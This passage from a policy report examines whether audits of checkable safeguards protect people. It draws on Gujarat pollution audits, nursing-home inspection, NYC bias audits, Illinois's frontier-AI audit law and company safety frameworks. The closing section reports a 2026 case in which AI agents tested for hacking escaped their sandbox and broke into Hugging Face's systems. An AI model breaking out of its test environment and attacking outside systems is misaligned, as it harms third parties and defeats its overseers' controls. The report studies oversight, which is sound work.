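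Ratings like these are weak evidence of how much a measure protects in practice. An expert who rates pre-release evaluation probably imagines a competent one, not the rushed one a company might carry out. Phishing training seemed valuable and early laboratory studies supported it, but Ho and colleagues found little benefit when busy employees could close the training page. Expert ratings of AI safeguards could be wrong in the same way, especially for safeguards that depend on people's care and attention.

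### Whether checkable safeguards protect less

An auditor could easily confirm each measure in the table, but the estimated benefits range from very small to very large. The studies outside AI therefore don't show that checkable measures protect less.

| Measure | Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor on an account | Meyer and colleagues: reviewed break-ins, scaled up to all business accounts | 99% fewer break-ins | Microsoft studied its own service; careful administrators may explain part of it |
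| Second factor throughout a company | Marsh McLennan: questionnaires matched with a year of claims | About 31% fewer incidents | Companies' own answers; each control considered alone |
| Enforced secure settings | Marsh McLennan: same data | Incidents 5.6 times as likely without them | Only 4% of companies lacked them |
| Training after a failed phishing exercise | Ho and colleagues: randomised trial of 19,789 employees | Clicks down 1.7 percentage points | One employer; clicks, not break-ins |
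| Cyber Essentials certificate | Insurer's comparison, cited by DSIT | 80% fewer claims | Organisations that certify may be more careful |
| Mandatory surgical checklist | Urbach and colleagues: Ontario hospitals before and after | No significant improvement | No random assignment; unclear how teams used it |

The table contains no judgment-based safeguards, so it can't show whether the protection claim is true. The closest evidence is Marsh McLennan's 2025 results on realistic exercises and better training, which are modest correlations.

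Among the checkable measures, those that software enforces did well in these studies, while the two that depend on people's attention, training and the Ontario checklist, did badly. An auditor who tries to log in without a second factor and fails has tested the barrier that an attacker would face. A training record or completed checklist proves only that someone went through a step, and the benefit depends on how much attention they paid. Six results are too few to establish a rule, and the strongest of them may be partly due to the companies being well run.

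If the pattern holds for frontier AI, the protection claim is probably wrong about authentication, sandbox isolation and caps on outbound data, where the auditor can test the barrier directly, and more likely to be right about release sign-offs and records that an evaluation took place. In the multitask model, the value of extra work on controls (B₁) would then differ greatly from one control to another. An audit could make a developer safer by rewarding enforced settings, but rewarding training certificates would use up effort for very little protection.

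### How far these results apply to frontier AI

Theft of model weights is the frontier AI risk most like an ordinary cyber-attack. Criminals use stolen passwords and exploit unpatched software at AI companies as they do elsewhere, so the evidence on authentication and patching probably applies well to these attackers. RAND's first two security levels are meant to stop roughly this group.

The evidence that these controls work is weaker for the capable attackers who most want the weights. These attackers choose their target and keep trying. If a second factor stops 76% of targeted attacks, as in Google's figures, and five such attacks are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one gets past it. Insurers and certification schemes deal mostly with common attacks and count how many happen. A developer could greatly reduce the number of ordinary break-ins and still lose its weights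 to a single targeted attack.

These studies are less relevant to misuse and loss of control. A second authentication factor doesn't stop a paying customer from asking a model for help with a weapon, and it doesn't affect whether a model behaves deceptively. The safeguards against those harms are mainly filters, evaluations and monitoring, so comparing how well they and authentication protect partly means comparing different harms. A developer choosing between them needs to know how likely each harm is as well as how well each safeguard works, and the security studies can't provide that information.

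A release review, like an operation, involves skilled people under time pressure who may treat a required step as a formality. Unlike surgical teams, AI developers face attackers who study their defences, and some models can recognise a test. Hospitals perform so many operations that researchers could find out within a few years whether Ontario's mandate had made a difference. Frontier developers release a few models a year and may never have experienced the catastrophe a review is meant to prevent, so a review could remain a formality for years without a rise in accidents that would reveal the problem.

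## Studies of what audits and inspections achieve

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a clean report regardless of the facts. This would especially undermine checkable safeguards, whose main advantage is that outsiders can rely on the result. Economists tested for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat by studying audits of factory pollution, which any competent auditor could measure.

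### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, samples their waste water and air emissions, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. This was despite rules that required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably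 not taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around two large cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by these checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

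Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading within the limit.

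Under the new system, that gap shrank to about 5 points. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did, so some false reporting continued. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the new system.

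About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The volume of waste water hadn't changed, so the plants hadn't just diluted it. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

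The legal limit was a number, and the auditors and colleges used the same methods, so honest auditors would have reported similar results. Yet auditors misreported pollution on a large scale when the plants they audited chose and paid them. An audit report can therefore be false even when the safeguard is checkable. A developer that picks the firm to test its access controls creates the same conflict of interest, although a large audit firm with a reputation to lose may be less willing to invent results.

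Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered. But auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

Random back-checks work well for catching an auditor who often lies. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-tested, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one is re-tested.

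Back-checks would be less useful for judging model evaluations than for judging pollution readings. If a second sample from the same chimney gives a very different reading, there is good reason to suspect the first, but a second team that gets a more worrying result from a model may just have found better prompts. An accuracy bonus would also need someone to decide which team was right, and auditors might earn it by copying the second team's habits.

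### A few broad standards against hundreds of rules

Honest inspectors can also disagree, and long lists of exact rules may make this more likely. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compares nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, such as respecting residents' dignity and providing a homelike environment. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most American inspectors also checked state rules, for a total of more than a thousand.

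Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to apply Australia's vague nursing home standards inconsistently. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse into about 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each side separately rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, the two sides gave the same rating in 88% of homes before they discussed their ratings.

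American studies found much less agreement. In one, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 violations, but agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited a day or so earlier. In a third study, both teams inspected the home at the same time and agreed on 58% of violations.

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the Australian percentages count agreement that a home met a standard and the American ones leave it out. Suppose two inspectors each check 500 rules and cite 20 violations, five of them the same. They agree on 5 of the 35 violations that either one cited, or 14%, but they gave the same rating on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection by pointing out that the Australian raters agreed on bad ratings as readily as on good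 ones, and that fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards.

In a study within one state, Wisconsin, pairs of nursing-home professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria and agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.78. Their ratings had almost no relationship to the number of violations that government inspectors had found under the full rulebook.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation on watching 103 inspections. American inspectors couldn't keep so many rules in mind, and one said her colleagues never used most of the state's rules and used 10% of them repeatedly. The American inspectors tended to decide from experience that something was wrong and then look for a rule to cite. An inspector who searched longer might record three violations where another recorded one. Australian inspectors had few enough standards to discuss each one, and they had to explain every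 rating to the home's managers.

The comparison is evidence against the assumption that specific rules are easier to verify. Each rule may be easy to check on its own, but inspectors who can't check them all will choose different ones. An auditor with three weeks at an AI company and a list of several hundred controls would have the same problem. Software could check some of the controls in full, which American nursing-home inspectors couldn't do. For the rest, a short list with evidence for every item would probably give more consistent results than a long list that auditors only sample.

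Vaguely worded standards would not be enough to make inspectors' ratings consistent. Australian nursing home inspectors could ask residents whether the place felt like home, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states rated homes differently. Frontier AI auditors have had much less time to agree on what a broad duty requires, such as the duty to evaluate a model well.

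### A simple bias ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to select job candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, and to publish the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

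For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because each decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Coverage depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score compared with other factors, so two employers with identical software may have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

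Nearly all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, but employers could also choose which results to publish. In *Auditing Work*, a companion study based on 16 interviews, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and such a case can cost much more than the city's fines.

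Auditors also didn't always calculate the ratio the same way. The law requires them to divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, so no ratio should exceed 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and found a ratio above 1 in 54% of them, usually because auditors differed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

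An auditor's choice of comparison group can determine whether a tool looks fair. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group of applicants, 50% of a second group and 40% of a third. An auditor who compares the third group with the first reports a ratio of 0.67, a possible sign of discrimination. Another auditor, who considers the first group too small for comparison, uses the second instead and reports 0.8.

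In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios for the audits that reported how many such applicants there were. In the worst case, with all of them in the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants resembled the others, 28% could have been. A few auditors tested the tool on randomly generated scores instead of real applicants, so their audits didn't measure how it treats people.

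Two auditors using the same data and comparison group would get the same ratio. Their disagreements were about what went into the calculation, as is often the case in capability evaluations. Simple figures that a law might require from AI developers would depend on similar choices. For example, the share of people with access to model weights who use two-factor authentication depends on whether the company counts contractors and automated accounts.

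The city's enforcement didn't correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The 17 may not all be actual violations, particularly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers them, but the gap suggests that the two reviews applied the law differently. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the website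 of DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits.

### The allegations against Delve

Security reports are closer to what a frontier developer would show an outsider. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, including many checkable ones such as login rules and access reviews. Business customers often ask for one before buying a service. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of faking compliance by producing false evidence, drafting auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that simply approved the reports.

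The allegations remain unproven. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, attributes them to a whistleblower and discusses what they would mean if accurate. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes them and says its customers' reports are similar because they use standard industry templates.

Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because two companies that use the same cloud service could honestly describe their login rules in the same words. Identical underlying records would be stronger evidence, because two real companies would have different account lists, dates and exceptions. A customer who receives only the finished report may be unable to check those records. If a regulator accepts such reports for AI developers, it could ask for a sample of the records and repeat some of the tests itself, much as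 the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### Evidence on displacement

Under Gujarat's old system, a plant could buy a false report for less than the cost of proper testing and probably changed very little to get it, so the report took little effort away from other work. Once auditors reported more truthfully, the dirtiest plants had a reason to spend money on cleaner waste water, and that money may have come from something else. Making auditors more honest therefore improves the safeguards they check, but it can also displace other work.

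The Gujarat experiment was well designed to detect displacement, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the two systems. But their final survey covered the same pollutants that the auditors measured. It can show that the plants' cuts in water pollution didn't come with a significant rise in air pollution, but not whether plants saved money on worker safety or on pollutants outside the audit.

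The nursing-home fieldwork is closer to a direct observation of displacement, at least among inspectors. When a new American procedure required long interviews with residents, inspectors often asked the early questions properly but rushed or skipped the later ones, because they ran out of time or the resident grew tired. Groups that cared about a particular rule lobbied the federal government to make inspectors fill in a form about it. Inspectors then paid more attention to that rule and had less time for the others.

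Braithwaite and Braithwaite also warn that if inspectors count how many residents attend activities, homes will wheel in sleeping residents, which raises the count and makes the activities worse for everyone else. One manager told them, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." They saw enough inspections to make the pattern believable, but they didn't measure how much time homes shifted between tasks or how much worse care became.

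We can learn less from Local Law 144, because the published audits began with the law and so don't show what employers did about bias before it. Nearly all of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the race and sex categories that the law names, not disability or age. Employers may have tested less for other kinds of bias after the law took effect, or may never have tested for them. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using its automated tools for New York jobs, which was a way to avoid the audit rather than displacement.

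The EU's Digital Services Act allows a more direct comparison between countable duties and duties that need judgment. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers both kinds of duty, including publishing regular reports on content moderation, which is countable, and reducing systemic risks to elections or public health, which needs judgment. The same auditor can examine both at one company. A platform that passed on the countable duties and failed on systemic risk might have moved effort towards the countable ones, but those may be easier to meet, or auditors may be more willing to fault a missing report than a poor judgment. Several years of results for one platform would be more informative, especially if its work on systemic risk got worse as its reporting improved.

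A randomised trial across frontier AI companies would be too small to detect much, because there are far fewer of them than plants in the Gujarat experiment. Randomisation could work inside one developer. Suppose the developer plans 40 evaluations in a year, and an auditor picks 20 at random and announces that it will examine those in detail. The developer records the hours its staff spend on elicitation in all 40. If the audited evaluations get more hours than similar ones did the year before, the hours spent on the other 20 help show where the extra effort came from. If those 20 get fewer hours than before, the audit has probably shifted effort away from them. If they get as many as before, the audit has added effort.

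## Rules, company policies and reviews for frontier AI

Illinois has ordered audits of frontier AI developers without waiting for such a trial. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. The engrossed bill, an earlier version that may differ in places from the signed Act, sets out what the auditor must examine and report.

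### What an Illinois auditor has to conclude

The audit covers compliance with one section of the bill, which requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The bill leaves the content of the framework to the developer, so much of what an Illinois auditor checks will be text that the developer wrote. The EU Code, by contrast, lists security measures that signatories have to match.

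| Matter | Wording of the engrossed bill | What records can settle | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" | Whether the framework exists, covers the ten subjects and is on the website | Whether a vague passage describes an approach at all |
| Conclusion | "whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied" | Which steps the developer took, and when | Whether the steps it missed were minor |
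| Internal controls | "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls" | Who holds which powers on paper | Whether those people could really stop a release |
| Access | "all materials reasonably necessary" | What the auditor requested and received | Whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion |
| Competence | "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" | The firm's past audits and the experts it has employed | Whether those experts can judge this developer's evaluations |

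The bill does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer followed 49 of the 50 steps in its framework but skipped the one that required giving the model tools during its biological-weapons evaluation. An auditor who counts steps would find 98% compliance, while one who thinks the skipped step was the most important would find that the developer did not substantially comply. The auditor must also describe each material deviation, explain it and give the developer's reasons. Readers could therefore learn about the skipped step whichever verdict the auditor reached, unless the auditor considered it immaterial or the developer redacted it.

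Besides checking compliance, auditors must assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. An organisation chart shows whether the company has designated someone, but auditors have to examine its safety culture to judge whether that person has real power. The bill gives no criteria for this part of the assessment, so auditors will have to use their own.

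The access clause covers "materials", including unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the Act. It does not mention interviews or tests on the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to persuade the developer that it is reasonably necessary. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. Those limits protect trade secrets and security, but they leave a second auditor less evidence for checking the first one's work.

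An audit firm can satisfy the competence clause by having experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm that has hired a few specialists seems to qualify. Homewood and colleagues rated the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and rated firms that evaluate AI models low on compliance reviews and high on AI expertise. One remedy they suggest is to hire one firm of each kind.

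Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The bill doesn't provide for a central fund, random assignment of auditors or re-testing of their findings, but it requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

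Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making a materially false statement about the framework and failing to comply with the framework. An auditor's poor opinion of the company's internal controls is not listed as a violation. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, so publication may worry developers more than the fine.

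The audit does not cover some of the bill's easiest duties to verify, because they are in other sections. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. It must also let staff who work on such risks raise concerns anonymously, and must send those staff monthly updates. An auditor could check both duties against dated records. The Illinois General Assembly evidently thought incident reports worth auditing, since it lets a developer comply through a federal regime instead only if that regime includes audits of those reports.

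### Other statutes and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per breach. The law does not require an outside audit, so the state would have to learn of a breach in some other way. New York's RAISE Act is a similar law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists both among the laws that built on companies' own frameworks.

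The 2025 drafts of two other Californian bills dealt with auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Registration might help a regulator exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not settle how auditors should judge an evaluation.

In September 2026, executives of six companies pledged, as part of the White House Accord, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The choice matters because an auditor might only check whether a company followed its framework, while an evaluator might only test one model.

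### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Several of these rules rely on companies' own frameworks, so the value of an audit depends on what those frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the ones on governance, and two colleagues then reviewed everything.

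Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, OpenAI's scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found in any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as commitments outsiders can hold a company to.

The Emirati company G42 scored 90% on external audit, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. No other company scored above 25%. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework and to seeking expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic commits to a review roughly once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues object that this leaves nobody assessing whether the company's controls work. OpenAI commits to having outsiders validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards,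 but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

The ranking of the three promises is a poor guide to which review would protect people most. G42's auditors would also verify compliance, and when Stelling and colleagues scored the company's internal audits, they noted that verifying compliance differs from assessing whether controls are effective. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. OpenAI's promise scored lowest, but stress-testing a filter gives an outsider information about protection that reading compliance files does not.

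A stated limit of the scoring is that it measures whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could commit to audits, hire an auditor without the necessary expertise and still score well. A company could also ignore its framework. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card (a public summary of test results) that it had promised.

Other raters have ranked the same companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to AI Lab Watch also considering practices outside the frameworks. In their own study, the reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. That probably improved the scores, but unlike the Australian nursing-home study, theirs can't show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

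### Three days late

Anthropic has published an account of its own failures to follow its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. On a page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. One finding was that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline.

This breach is very easy to verify. An auditor needs only the dates of the previous and latest evaluations, and any two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Anthropic believes the delay did no harm and may have helped, because its teams used the time to improve their elicitation. The company judged that this and the other lapses it found posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

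The same review found a lapse that is harder to assess. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or giving it many attempts and keeping the best. A model that solves a dangerous task 20% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An evaluation without repeated attempts could therefore make a model look harmless when a user who keeps trying could get the answer.

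An auditor could see the gap in the logs, but not how much it changed the results. Anthropic believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It had disclosed the gaps in its internal report on the models' capabilities and said it was now tracking them systematically.

Anthropic listed two further lapses. It had replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy with ones it considered better, without first changing the policy. In one domain, its evaluations were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy required, because Anthropic could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

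These are the company's judgments of its own conduct, and it had an incentive to reach them, but its explanation of the three days is plausible. If that explanation is right, an auditor who strictly enforced the deadline would have pushed the teams to stop work on the part of the evaluation that most affects safety. This would be a small example of the displacement that the multitask model predicts. But a deadline can also protect safety, because without one a company could keep postponing an evaluation while people used the model.

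### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a more conditional policy. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead.

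The newer policy requires two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for improving safeguards, which the company describes as public but not as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the evidence about the company's models, the protections in place and why it considers the remaining risk justified.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for two kinds of outside check. One is the annual review of procedure, which the policy keeps from the older version, along with the wording about outcomes that Stelling and colleagues had criticised. The clause does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

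The other check is a review of the substance of a Risk Report. The outside reviewer must consider whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and must give reasons for any disagreement with its main claims. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and restricts them only to protect confidential information. This is a real change from Stelling and colleagues' earlier assessment, in which all twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

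Anthropic promises the procedural review, which is the easier of the two, every year, but it has to commission the substantive one in only two cases. The first is when the Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded can automate AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, requests it. Beyond those cases, Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review.

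METR published its review of the February 2026 risk report, including its objections to the report's evidence. But Anthropic's page of updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, contains the company's own findings from October 2024 and no result from an outside review of procedure.

An annual reviewer would also have to decide which version of the policy to apply, because Anthropic put five into effect between 24 February and 8 July. Most of the changes were small, and the company publishes a marked-up comparison with most of them, so the reviewer could work out which text applied on any day. But some clauses would be very hard to breach. Anthropic undertakes to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures. A reported departure complies with that clause however much protection it removed, so a reviewer could fault only an unreported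 one under it. The policy adds that the company should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

### Three ways to judge compliance

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods a reviewer could use to decide whether a company has followed its framework. The simplest is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and non-compliant. This is cheap, and outsiders can see which sentence of the framework each grade refers to, but reviewers may interpret a vaguely worded commitment differently.

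Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can translate the framework into controls before the review begins. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls, as financial auditors do. This method turns vague promises into yes-or-no questions, but building the controls costs money, and rigid ones can slow the company's response to a new risk.

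A third method grades how mature a process is, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, the company makes few forecasts or none. At the third, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and uses them in decisions. At the fourth, it measures their accuracy. This method is also expensive, and it rewards continual improvement of a process even where a single fix would be enough.

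An auditor's choice of method can change the verdict on whether a developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "solicit internal and external feedback" on its report about a model's capabilities. It emails the report to two outside experts on a Friday afternoon, receives one brief reply on Sunday, and releases the model on Monday.

| Method | Question the reviewer answers | Likely verdict |
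|---|---|---|
| Grade the commitment as written | Did the company ask for outside feedback? | Pass, though a strict reviewer might object |
| Test controls | Did two experts have the report ten working days before the decision? | Fail, if the company adopted such a control |
| Grade the process | Does the company seek feedback consistently and use it in decisions? | Probably below the target level |

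The control gives the clearest result, but only because someone chose ten working days. The company would have passed if it had chosen one day. Translating a framework into controls therefore makes it easier to check, but the company still influences the criteria. All five controls in the safety-case example could also work perfectly even if the argument were wrong. Process grading comes closer to measuring results at its higher levels, because a forecast can be checked against what happened. However, few safeguards produce feedback that quickly.

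The evidence a reviewer sees limits all three methods. Homewood and colleagues divide it into four tiers: organisation charts and board minutes; process documents; staff interviews; and technical evidence, such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the model. Their most modest proposal relies on the first tier, grades the framework as written, and lets the company disclose only that a review took place. Their most thorough proposal uses all four tiers and a full set of controls, requires a published summary, and delays some of the company's actions until it complies in key areas. The Illinois bill requires more publication than that, but it doesn't hold back a release after a bad audit.

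### Whether self-written rules reward vagueness

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to evaluating its models every three months and another to evaluating them "regularly". If both take three months and three days, the first has violated its framework and could face a fine in Illinois, while the second has complied. The second could take six months and still argue that it had complied. An audit would increase the second developer's advantage by giving it a clean report.

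Companies used loose wording in their frameworks before any state required an audit. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including a pause in development. Some commitments also became weaker. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

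In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and a revised footnote extended that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. An auditor applying the new text would have no reason to fail Anthropic because such an insider could steal its model weights, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks. Outsiders can debate the change only because Anthropic recorded it publicly. Anthropic may also have been realistic about what its security could achieve, and a commitment it couldn't meet would not have protected the weights.

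The incentive is real, but these examples can't show that audits strengthen it, because the companies weren't yet legally required to be audited. Some pressures work in the other direction. Public scores penalise discretionary language. The Illinois bill requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification that journalists and competitors can read. A company might also want to make exact promises to show customers that it is careful, though that works only if customers compare frameworks.

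Defenders of the present approach reply that the first public commitments are bound to be imperfect. A regulator who wrote detailed evaluation rules at the start of 2026 would have had few substantive standards to draw on and might have put poor methods into law. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Once one company has adopted a provision, others find it harder to call that provision impractical, and the best provisions combined would score 54%, three times the median. Anthropic's three-day lapse also supports the reply. Outsiders know about it because the policy contained a number and the company checked itself against it.

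Company-written frameworks are justified as a start, but checking compliance with them is only part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards. A review limited to the company's own framework mostly does the first. Frameworks meant as a start should also become more exact over time, and the record so far is mixed.

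Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer list every commitment that was too vague to judge, and that the company rewrite those commitments. An Illinois auditor could include such a list in the published report, next to the deviations. The state's emergency management agency must report any recommended changes to the Act by January 2029 and every year after that. By the first deadline, the agency should have received the first audit reports and could count how many commitments the auditors had been unable to test.

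## The 2026 incidents: would an audit have caught the failed safeguards?

Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, but the 2026 incidents allow a rough test of what an auditor might have found. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. In each case an auditor could have helped only if a record or setting showed the weakness beforehand and the audit covered it.

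### Hugging Face and the isolation of tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed some.

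OpenAI had switched off the filters that protect its public service. This is normal when testing a model's full capabilities, but it left the sandbox as the main barrier between models skilled at hacking and the outside world. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software.

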